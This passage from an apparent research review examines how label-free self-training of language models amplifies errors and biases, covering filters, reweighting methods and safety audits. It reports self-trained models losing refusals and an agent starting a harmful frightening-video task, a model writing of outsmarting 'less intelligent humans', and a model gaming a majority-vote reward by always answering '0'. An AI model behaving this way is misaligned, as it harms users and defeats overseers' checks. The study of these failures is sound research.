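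One graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba to English by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of refinement, on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect). GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second revision a perfect score, while the human rater gave it −11, the same score as the original translation.

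The acceptance rule can produce this growth by itself. A revision may get a higher score because it is better or because the model overrates it, and the rule keeps both. Over ten rounds, the overrated revisions accumulate. The experiment involved no training, although Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that self-preference grows in self-rewarding training loops. It does show that selection by a flawed judge can inflate the judge's scores, which could also happen in systems such as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding Llama 2.

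### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as amplification. From the first fine-tuned model to the peak, the right-leaning share in GPT-2 rose by 13.9 points, the gender gap in Qwen2.5-0.5B by at most 7.2, and the share of female labels by 7. None of these would have met a 15-point threshold. The scales are not comparable, so a 7-point change in how often a model recognises women's professions could matter more than a 15-point change in a score for mysticism. Still, a study that counts any steady rise as amplification will find it more often than one that requires a large jump.

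Selection explains much of the remaining difference between these results. In the runs where planted traits mostly faded, each model was trained to imitate the previous model's outputs, with no selection among them. The GPT-2 news experiment, however, used deterministic generation, which suppresses less likely continuations, and the image model always chose its preferred label. Preference training selected the latest model's style directly. This pattern fits the earlier mathematical result that training without selection leaves average behaviour unchanged.

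Temperature explains the biography results less well, because Proskurina and colleagues sampled at 0.9, which favors likely tokens only slightly. That small effect can still add up over several rounds. If one token decided between two stereotyped options and the model gave one of them two-thirds of the probability, five rounds of exact copying at this temperature would raise its share to about 76%. The real openings and examples should have limited the effect, so temperature may be only part of the explanation.

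Restarts protect against some kinds of amplification but not others. They removed most of the trait's growth in preference training, where it accumulated in the weights, but they did not keep the gender gap at its starting level. Taori and Hashimoto also restarted training in every round, and in both cases the bias could pass from one round to the next through the data.

The origin of a bias may also matter. In Ren and colleagues' theory, a chain of learners moves toward the learners' prior beliefs, and each restart restores those beliefs. Restarts should therefore make a planted trait fade if the initial model has little of it, but they could keep renewing a stereotype already present in that model. The results broadly follow this pattern, but no study here has compared a planted and an existing bias in the same model with the same measure. The centrist version of GPT-2 is only a partial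 exception, because centre articles already made up 47.9% of the model's output before fine-tuning.

The amount of data also matters, because larger samples reduce random variation but not systematic effects. With samples of only 30 or 40 responses, the difference between the results for 24 and 26 seed examples more likely reflects instability than a threshold between those numbers. The gender gap grew in an experiment that used nearly 28,000 biographies per round, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

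There is less evidence that model size matters. The studies that found growing social biases used small language models, but Roe and colleagues saw occasional amplification in models of 4, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Taori and Hashimoto found much the same pattern in larger versions of GPT-2. Xu and colleagues found less self-bias in larger models, but that finding is about how a model grades its own work, not what it learns from training on it.

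### The missing experiment

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used a majority-vote reward to train small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests. They found that voting generally strengthened whichever response was already more common, refusing or complying. In some cases refusals came to dominate even though compliance had been more common at first, perhaps because refusals tend to end in the same words and so win votes more easily.

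That study started from tendencies the models already had. No published experiment appears to have planted a social bias or spurious pattern in the seed tasks of a complete label-free reinforcement-learning loop and followed it through training. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues still described detecting bias amplification from seed data as an open challenge.

Such an experiment could start from the 500 problems used in SeRL and make two versions that differ in only one feature. To plant a social bias, one version could make every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, while the other splits both professions evenly between women and men. To plant a spurious pattern, one version could use the word "altogether" only in problems that require addition, while the other also uses it in problems that require multiplication. The difference has to be in the questions, because the loop never uses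 the seed answers.

These two cases would test different things. A vote on the final number doesn't depend on the nurse's gender, so it would favour the stereotype only if stereotyped responses happened to match the majority answer more often. A habit of adding whenever a problem contains the word "altogether" can change the answer, and the vote would reinforce it wherever most rollouts shared it. Existing results suggest that the stereotype would mostly persist and the shortcut would sometimes grow, but this is a guess.

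After every round, the researchers would need to measure how many new tasks contain the planted feature, how often the winning answers rely on it, and how the model behaves on a fixed set of outside tests, including problems where the shortcut fails. The first batch of tasks, written before any training, would be the baseline.

Several comparison runs would help locate the cause. Training on the same tasks with true answers would show what the vote contributes, and imitation without a reward would show what happens without selection. Freezing the set of tasks would separate changes in the solver from changes in the proposer. Another run should remove the human seeds from the prompts after the first round. SeRL puts two of them in every prompt, which would keep reintroducing a planted bias even if the loop itself tended to weaken it.

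The experiment would also need many repeats. In the document trials, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. If it were equally rare here, ten runs would have only a 37% chance of including a case, and it would take 66 runs to reach a 95% chance. A consistent push from the vote should be detectable in far fewer runs, because it would move most of them in the same direction.

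## Audits of models that trained themselves

Researchers can also compare a model that has already trained itself with its starting model, without planting a trait first. Such an audit shows what changed but often doesn't show why. The most extensive one found that three self-training systems became less safe, but the cause may be further training in general rather than a bias that self-training amplified.

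### Safety before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Spurious Rewards*, tested four Absolute Zero models, which had practised on Python tasks they wrote themselves. The researchers sent harmful requests without any tricks to get around refusals, and automatic judges classified the responses. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after self-training. The last column shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused, which the researchers measured only for the coding models.

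| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Chance alone could explain a drop of 4.5 points on HarmBench, which has only 400 requests, but it can't easily explain the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000.

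To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7-billion-parameter models again for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downward in both runs, and they describe the loss as gradual and cumulative. Each check has a standard error of over 2 points, and the chart shows smoothed curves, so the evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence that it was gradual.

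The audit also covered two agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. AgentGen, based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, generates simulated environments and planning tasks, then learns from attempts at those tasks. Its safety score fell on a benchmark of 2,000 test cases.

SEAgent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO and trained on automatically generated tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 risky cases, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on cases involving phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on those involving CAPTCHAs. These categories are small, and the two phishing percentages can't come from the same small number of cases, so the number of scored cases apparently differed between the two versions.

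In one case, a user asked SEAgent to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before self-training, but afterward it opened an image editor and began the task.

### Loss of refusals or gain in ability

Some of the decline in safety may come from greater ability, because a model that gets better at following instructions will probably also follow harmful ones more completely. A failed attempt at a harmful request can count as safe. On HEx-PHI, for example, a judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counts as unsafe. Self-training raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on LiveCodeBench from 19.9% to 31.7%, and SEAgent's success rate on word-processor tasks from 4.4% to 31.8%.

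The RedCode-Gen results are better evidence that the models became more willing to comply, because that column counts only clear refusals. Of 160 requests for malicious code, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 50 before self-training and one afterwards. The larger model refused 52 before and eight afterwards. SEAgent also went from refusing the video request to attempting it.

### Why a decline need not be amplification

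The Absolute Zero models started from base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, so their refusals may have been fragile from the start. This doesn't explain AgentGen's decline, because its starting model had already received that training.

Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions from an Absolute Zero run with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and found only ordinary coding work, nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They link this result to earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded safety training.

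Refusals weakened in the imitation run, so they can weaken without a reward. Imitation may not be inherently more damaging, though, because this run may simply have changed the model more. The run also used data from the loop, so it doesn't test whether human-written coding tasks would have had the same effect.

Amplification of a seed bias is an unlikely explanation for the Absolute Zero results for two other reasons. Absolute Zero started from one trivial program, which contains no obvious bias toward harmful answers. Python checked the solutions, so the decline can't have come from a majority vote that rewarded wrong answers. The mix of tasks the model wrote for itself could still have contributed to the decline, for instance by including thousands of coding requests and none that it should refuse.

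Khattar and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models with a majority-vote reward on competition mathematics alone. They also trained the same models on a mixture of mathematics and 50 harmless everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to one set of prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and harmless instructions |
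|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4–5 | 4 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Majority voting on mathematics hardly changed these results, so label-free training doesn't always weaken refusals. Adding harmless instructions made every model comply with more harmful requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more likely to follow harmful ones too. However, the runs with added instructions lasted 350 steps instead of 250, and no run used human ratings on the same instructions. The instructions could therefore have caused the increase even without majority voting.

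Further runs could separate the possible causes of Absolute Zero's decline.

| Comparison run | If further training in general weakens refusals | If the loop amplifies a skew in its own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, human-written coding tasks | Similar decline | Smaller decline |
| Self-written tasks, frozen after the first batch | Similar decline | Smaller decline |
| Two sets of seed programs, one with many hacking tools and one with none | Similar decline from both | Declines that grow further apart during training |

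Researchers should compare these runs at points where the models have moved equally far from their starting model, for example at the same KL divergence. Repeating the runs with the instruction-tuned version of the same model would show how much starting from a base model matters. Researchers should also count refusals separately from failed attempts to help. They should test more than one prompt format, because Absolute Zero trained its models with a different chat template from the one in the audit.

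### A disturbing passage from Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues, who built Absolute Zero, reported what they called an "uh-oh moment" in a run with Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, while planning a new task, the model proposed an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues argued that self-improving systems still need oversight.

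The prompt explains much of the passage. According to the prompt, the program had to require deep reasoning, a "test subject" would have to work out the answer, and the exercise was an IQ test. The proposer also received a higher reward when the solver usually failed. A plan to outsmart the reader is close to the assigned task, but the model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself.

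The passage does show that a training loop with reliable answer-checking can still produce alarming text. Absolute Zero's rewards depend on the format of a response and the results of running code, so they don't penalize a hostile plan that leads to a valid program, or faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In another example from the Llama run, the model wrote that a variable contained the invented word "codecandide" when it contained "code", but still predicted the program's output correctly.

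One passage can't show that training made such text more common, or that the model would act on it. Zhao and colleagues say they saw several concerning examples but don't give a rate. A proper test would give the starting model and later versions the same prompt thousands of times, and have people rate the plans without knowing which version wrote them. A claim that the starting model never writes such passages would need a large sample. If it wrote one in every 1,000 attempts, it would take about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

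### The lack of social-bias audits

No published audit appears to have measured social bias in a language model before and after label-free reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues list the amplification of social biases among the risks they didn't examine. The closest evidence comes from Proskurina and colleagues, who trained a model to continue biographies it had written, without any reward.

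Their tests could be used for such an audit. Besides the gap in recognising men's and women's professions, they measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype, and with a broader benchmark called SOFA. The weights of the Absolute Zero models and their starting models are public, so researchers could run all three tests without training anything. The results would show whether bias changed, but finding the cause would again require comparison runs.

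### What laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic has tried label-free training on a much more capable model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples as true or false without seeing any correct labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels that fit together. For a set D of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

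$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled correct. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

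The search typically starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early in the search, which helps it escape a poor set of labels.

With Llama 3 models, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. For judging which response was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues then had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning, which makes the process label-free.

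The label-free assistant had a similar average score to one whose reward model was trained on production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Both assistants were scored by the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. Scores this broad can't show whether the assistants differed in stereotypes, flattery or political leaning, and an assistant would not lose points for a bias that the scoring model shared.

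The method is limited to finding concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. But it predicted whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The model evidently had strong associations between gender and writing style. These helped because the task was to predict gender, but they would be a bias in a task where gender should not matter.

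In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the most prominent concept is the wrong one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to word problems, with a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The note lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

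Canavan and colleagues found a similar effect with political leaning. When they asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were true, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods either prompted the model or read its internal activity, and they did not test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But if a reward model learned from such labels, reinforcement learning could push an assistant toward one side's opinions while appearing to reward truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

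DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a partly label-free process for training a model to write and check mathematical proofs. Training alternates between the two skills. As proofs become harder to check, the system spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new labels, which improve the verifier without human annotation. A second check looks for faults that the verifier has invented. But if the verifier consistently misses a real fault, a flawed proof could enter the training data labelled as correct.

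These papers show that two major laboratories have used label-free signals in serious training runs, but they do not disclose how much released general-purpose models were trained this way. Anthropic's experiment does not establish that any released Claude model learned from labels of this kind. An outside audit of bias would most need access to a general-purpose model just before and just after its label-free training, and the papers do not provide that access.

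## Filters and reweighting: choosing which self-made data to train on

Many proposed remedies for error amplification change what the model trains on. Without knowing the correct answers, a program can discard questions, give some answers less weight, or overrule the majority answer. These methods have prevented collapse in several small models. They are much less effective when most rollouts share the same wrong answer, and their developers have tested them for accuracy but not for social bias.

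### SeRL's four filters

Fang and colleagues built four filters into SeRL, a loop that generates new mathematics problems from 500 seed problems. The table shows what each filter discards and how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored after training without that filter. Before training, the model scored 47.6% on MATH-500 and 46.4% on TabMWP, a set of math problems that come with tables.

| Filter left out | What the filter discards | MATH-500 (%) | TabMWP (%) |
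|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| Similarity | Problems that share too many words, in the same order, with an earlier problem (a ROUGE-L score above 0.7) | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| Keywords | Problems with words such as "graph", "picture", "map" or "draw", and problems that begin with punctuation or a non-English character | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Length | Problems with fewer than 3 or more than 150 words | 47.6 | 60.1 |
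| Agreement | Problems on which the most common answer has less than 20% or more than 80% of the votes | 11.6 | 10.2 |

Leaving out any one of the similarity, keyword and length filters lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 to 5 points, which was most or all of the gain from training. On TabMWP, these three runs kept more than half of the gain. Their MATH-500 scores differ by less than the standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment doesn't show which filter matters most.

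Without the agreement filter, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps as it came to give "0" as its final answer whatever the question. In one case, it correctly converted the point (0, 3) to the polar coordinates (3, π/2) and then answered "0". On ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, its accuracy fell from 84.6% before training to 1.5%.

Fang and colleagues blame questions that are too hard for the model. The model's answers to such a question scatter, so a stock answer can win with few votes. If three of 16 rollouts answer "0" and the other 13 all differ, "0" wins with 19% of the votes and earns the full reward. This can happen on many unrelated hard questions, and "0" is then the only answer that training rewards on all of them. The lower limit of 20% excludes these questions.

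The upper limit may matter just as much. Fang and colleagues mainly used Reinforce++, which compares rollouts across the batch, so a unanimous question can still produce an advantage. They write that it produces none in either GRPO or Reinforce++, but by their own formula this is true of Reinforce++ only if the whole batch is unanimous. Suppose every rollout for one problem in a batch of 16 answers "0", and the other 15 problems have 62.5% agreement. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each "0" gets an advantage of +0.74. Without an upper limit, training would keep reinforcing a stock answer that was already unanimous. Fang and colleagues removed both limits at once, so their test doesn't show which one prevented the collapse.

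With all four filters, the model did not collapse in six rounds of training, but it stopped improving after the third. Its MATH-500 score stayed between 52.0% and 52.7%.

### What an agreement band leaves in place

Requiring a minimum level of agreement among sampled answers removes the questions on which voting is least reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. But the filter still keeps a wrong answer if enough samples agree on it.

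In the earlier remainder example, the wrong answer "4" has 62.5% of the votes, so the question passes a band of 0.2 to 0.8. One full vote update with β = 1 raises that share to 81.9%, which is above the band, so the question drops out of training. This stops "4" from reaching 100%, but the correct answer "13" has already fallen from 25% to 12.1%, and nothing in the loop will raise it again.

In practice the question would drop out gradually, because SeRL measures agreement with only 16 votes. A question passes if its top answer gets 12 votes or fewer, which still happens about a third of the time when the true share of "4" is 81.9%, and about 3% of the time when it is 92.5%. SeRL also writes new problems instead of repeating old ones, so the band would limit the mistake on a type of problem rather than on one fixed question.

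The errors that pass the filter may be more harmful than the ones it removes. A mistake that gets 10 of 16 votes on one question is probably common on similar questions too, so it is less likely to cancel out than a scattered error.

Wei and colleagues also check the ratio of votes between the two most common answers. This removes questions where those answers are nearly tied and a few lucky votes can decide the pseudo-label. In the remainder example, "4" has two and a half times as many votes as "13", so the vote doesn't look close.

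Simple agreement filters also stop working as training continues. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL and discarded questions whose top answer received less than 10% or 20% of the votes. The pseudo-labels were more accurate at first, but the advantage faded as the model's answers converged and fewer questions fell below the cutoff. Reward accuracy was no better than without the filter.

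How much a filter matters also depends on how training uses the answers that pass. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a slowly updated copy of the model sees a self-generated answer and explanation, and the model in training learns from the copy's predictions instead of imitating the answer. Without filters, this raised the average score by 5.2 points. One filter added 2.7 points, and a second, based on agreement, added another 2.3. With both filters off and 75% of the answers replaced with wrong ones, the model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score, while a model that imitated the answers directly finished 4.4 points below. But the method also gained 3.1 points when the copy saw no answer or explanation, so it may have tolerated the wrong answers mainly because it made little use of them.

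### Changing the weight of each vote

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses minority answers rather than discarding whole questions. It treats every distinct answer as a possible pseudo-label, computes the GRPO update for each, and adds the updates, giving more weight to answers with more votes. The actual weights follow a bell-shaped curve, but the table illustrates the effect with weights proportional to the votes, applied to the remainder example before any clipping.

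| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from a plain vote | Advantage from weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| 13 (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | −0.42 |
| 7 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.62 |

The weighting cuts the push by more than half but doesn't reverse it.

RESTRAIN has two other parts. If the top answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, the method treats every rollout as wrong, sets all the rewards to zero and gives each rollout an advantage of −1. It also scales the update for each question by a fixed weight, which is larger where the starting model's answers agreed more. Neither part helps with the remainder question. "4" has far too many votes to trigger the penalty, and the fixed weight favours questions on which the starting model was confident, even if it was wrong.

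The ablation used Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 38.0% on six benchmarks before training and 51.0% after training with RESTRAIN. Without answer weighting, training collapsed and the average was 37.5%. Without the penalty it was 42.1%, and without the fixed weights it was 47.7%. Yu and colleagues also tried skipping the low-agreement questions instead of penalising them, which worked about as well as having no penalty. The benefit therefore came from discouraging scattered answers rather than filtering them out. The method is sensitive to its settings, and accuracy dropped sharply when they doubled the penalty or applied it to questions with up to four votes for the top answer.

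Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, try to preserve variety in the reasoning. Their method, EVOL-RL, converts the reasoning in each rollout into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares these lists. If $\bar{s}_i$ is rollout i's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ its similarity to the closest rollout on either side, its novelty is

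$$u_i = 1 - \frac{\bar{s}_i + m_i}{2}$$

The method rescales novelty from 0 to 1, separately for the majority and the minority. Rollouts with the majority answer then get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the rest get one between −1 and −0.5. The most original derivation of "13" therefore always scores below the most routine derivation of "4". Rewarding novelty would also encourage the model to find new arguments for "4". Zhou and colleagues prove that their objective preserves several lines of reasoning, but the proof concerns correct ones.

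EVOL-RL addresses the loss of variety that voting causes. After training with EVOL-RL on the MATH training set, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 47.6% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.4% before training and 23.2% after TTRL. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for varied word choice and relaxes GRPO's clipping rule so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability, and the novelty reward was not always the main reason for such gains. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on AIME 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025, it scored 17.1% with the full method, 15.9% without the novelty reward and 4.6% with TTRL. The novelty reward mattered much more when they trained the model on MATH-500.

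### Checking the winning answer again

The methods so far never overrule the majority. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold a second vote that can. The model first answers a question 16 times. A temporary copy then takes one training step that makes its most confident word choices less likely, and answers the question another 16 times. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of answer a in the two votes, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

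$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a) + p_1(a)}$$

An answer needs support in both votes to score well. In the remainder example, the first vote gave 62.5% to "4" and 25% to "13". If the altered copy gives "4" 12.5% of its votes and "13" 50%, "4" scores 0.21 and the correct answer, "13", wins with 0.33. If it gives each answer 37.5%, "4" still wins, by 0.47 to 0.30. The method therefore depends on the alteration reducing support for the wrong answer more than for the right one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce an error when both votes share the same strong bias.

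The second vote also contributed little in the ablation. On five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3% with the full method and 56.0% when a plain vote chose the pseudo-label. The average fell to 53.4% when training always included the altered copy's responses, rather than only once the model's answers mostly agreed. The rule about which responses to train on therefore mattered more than the attempt to correct wrong majorities.

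CoVerRL checks the reasoning behind the majority answer. The model judges up to eight of the solutions that reached that answer, and the question stays in training only if the model accepts more than half of them. The model learns to judge without labels by training on equal numbers of solutions with the majority answer, which it treats as correct, and solutions with the least common answer, which it treats as incorrect. In the remainder example, it would learn to accept a derivation of "4", even though that answer is wrong, and to reject the derivation of "7", which is also wrong. The correct answer, "13", would avoid being labeled incorrect only because "7" has fewer votes.

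A judge that learns from votes can be more accurate than the votes. If most majorities are right, the model can learn general signs of faulty reasoning and then detect them even in a solution whose answer is popular. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the filter removed about 22% of wrong solutions at first and nearly 50% later in training, while discarding only about 5% of correct ones. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%, whereas with TTRL it fell from about 95% to 80%. But when the wrong answer had more than 20% of the votes, the filter caught only about 40% of the errors.

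The ablation supports training the judge. Across four benchmarks, the model's first attempts averaged 36.9% with the full CoVerRL method, 34.6% without the filter and 33.4% with the filter but an untrained judge, compared with 33.1% for TTRL. Pan and colleagues used looser clipping for CoVerRL than for TTRL, which could have favoured CoVerRL. But with an untrained judge, CoVerRL scored only 0.3 points above TTRL, which suggests that clipping explains little of the difference.

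### How large the gains are

The table shows the four methods' average accuracy in per cent. The benchmarks differ between methods, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. EVOL-RL's training questions came from MATH. Its averages, and OctoThinker's starting average, are calculated from the individual scores in the papers.

| Method | Model | Before training | Majority vote | Method | True answers |
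|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RESTRAIN | OctoThinker-8B | 14.2 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| EVOL-RL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.4 | – |
| EVOL-RL | Qwen3-8B-Base | 31.5 | 41.0 | 46.0 | – |
| Dual Consensus | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
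| CoVerRL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | – |
| CoVerRL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | – |
| CoVerRL | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | – |

Every method beat plain voting in its own paper. On Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN nearly matched training on true answers, but that result depends on one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9% against 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, training on true answers was ahead by an average of 2 points.

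Evaluation settings also affect these comparisons. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 68.0% on MATH-500 in the RESTRAIN paper and 67.4% in the EVOL-RL paper, but 47.4% in the Dual Consensus paper. This gap of about 20 points probably comes from differences in prompts and answer formats, and it is larger than any method's advantage over voting in the table.

### A proposal for managing seed data

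All four reweighting methods take their questions as given, so none addresses task skew. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues, who also measured the variety of task sets with and without seeds, proposed a system that would address it.

Their system would compare the generated tasks to measure variety and estimate their difficulty from how consistently the model answers them. It would drop tasks of little value, keep those that fill gaps and that the model can still learn from, and bring back useful tasks from earlier rounds. If the range of tasks began to shrink, the system would put the whole seed set in the proposer's prompt, which had produced the most variety in their one-round comparison. A second part would track the model's uncertainty on new tasks, treat a fall as a sign that the model had mastered a topic, and move on to less explored ones.

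Yu and colleagues have not tested the system. Estimating difficulty from agreement has the same flaw as SeRL's band, because the system would count a topic as mastered even if every answer made the same mistake. Showing the proposer more seeds would also bring back any skew in the seeds.

### How a filter can add bias

A filter can create a skew that neither the seeds nor the starting model had. Suppose half of the generated problems use one dialect and half another, and a filter keeps 90% of the first kind but 80% of the second. If the proposer reproduces the mix that passed, the ratio of the first dialect to the second would grow by a factor of 1.125 each round. After ten rounds, the first dialect would account for 76% of the problems. The two seeds in every SeRL prompt would slow this drift.

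Even SeRL's keyword filter could have this effect. It excludes problems that ask for a plot or mention a graph. This makes sense for a text-only model, but it also removes some questions the model could answer in words. Fang and colleagues found that the agreement filter made little difference to how much wording the generated problems shared with the seeds. That check would not reveal a shift in topics or in the people the problems describe.

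The risk is greater when the same tool filters the training data and grades the result. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been used for both. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier, which closes at the end of 2026. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. It wrongly flags African-American English, writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people, and reclaimed slurs as toxic more often than other text. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

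Suppose such a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 harmless posts in one dialect and 50 of 1,000 in another. Deleting the flagged posts leaves 800 in the first dialect and 950 in the second. If the developer then checks the remaining posts with the same classifier, it flags none of them. A model trained on these posts may write less in the first dialect, and the classifier will give it a good score for doing so. To find the error, someone would have to read the deleted posts.

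Hartmann and colleagues conclude that errors in the filter become invisible at both ends and that the process amplifies them. In their position paper, they piece the cycle together from many studies but do not measure how much the errors grow. Their examples also concern the text used for a model's initial training, not reinforcement learning.

SeRL nevertheless has a similar structure, because it uses the same vote to choose which problems to keep and which answers to reward. A common wrong answer can therefore pass the filter and earn the full reward. Fang and colleagues could see the collapse in their ablation because MATH-500 has reference answers. In a field without them, a developer who monitored only agreement would have seen what looked like steady progress.

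Using a language model as the quality filter brings in that model's preferences. Yu and colleagues, who made the seed-data proposal, gave several models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better response in 36% of them and GPT-5.1 in 54%. With explicit scoring criteria, both reached 75%.

### Which problems each filter can detect

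The table compares the filters on the three kinds of bias. "No" means that a filter doesn't measure that bias, although it may still change it by accident. Some social biases would be easy to measure without true answers, for example by counting how often the nurses in generated problems are women, but none of these methods does this.

| Filter or method | Reward error | Task skew | Social bias |
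|---|---|---|---|
| SeRL: similarity | No | Near-copies only | No |
| SeRL: keywords | No | Listed words only | No |
| SeRL: length | No | Very short or long problems only | No |
| SeRL: agreement band | Likely errors where few rollouts agree | No | No |
| RESTRAIN | Likely errors where few rollouts agree | No | No |
| EVOL-RL | No | No; it compares solutions to the same question | No |
| Dual Consensus | If the wrong answer loses enough votes in the second round | No | No |
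| CoVerRL | Up to about half of wrong solutions in one test | No | No |
| Seed-data management (untested) | Likely errors where few rollouts agree | Yes, if the similarity measure reflects the skew | No |
| Toxicity classifier | No | No | Some openly abusive text, with more false alarms for some groups |

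## Remedies that bring in information from outside the model

Filters based on a model's own votes can't correct a mistake that most of its rollouts share. Other remedies add a source that may not share the mistake, such as a second model, a proof checker, a collection of documents, human examples or written scoring criteria. Each source can also introduce its own errors and biases.

### Votes from a second model

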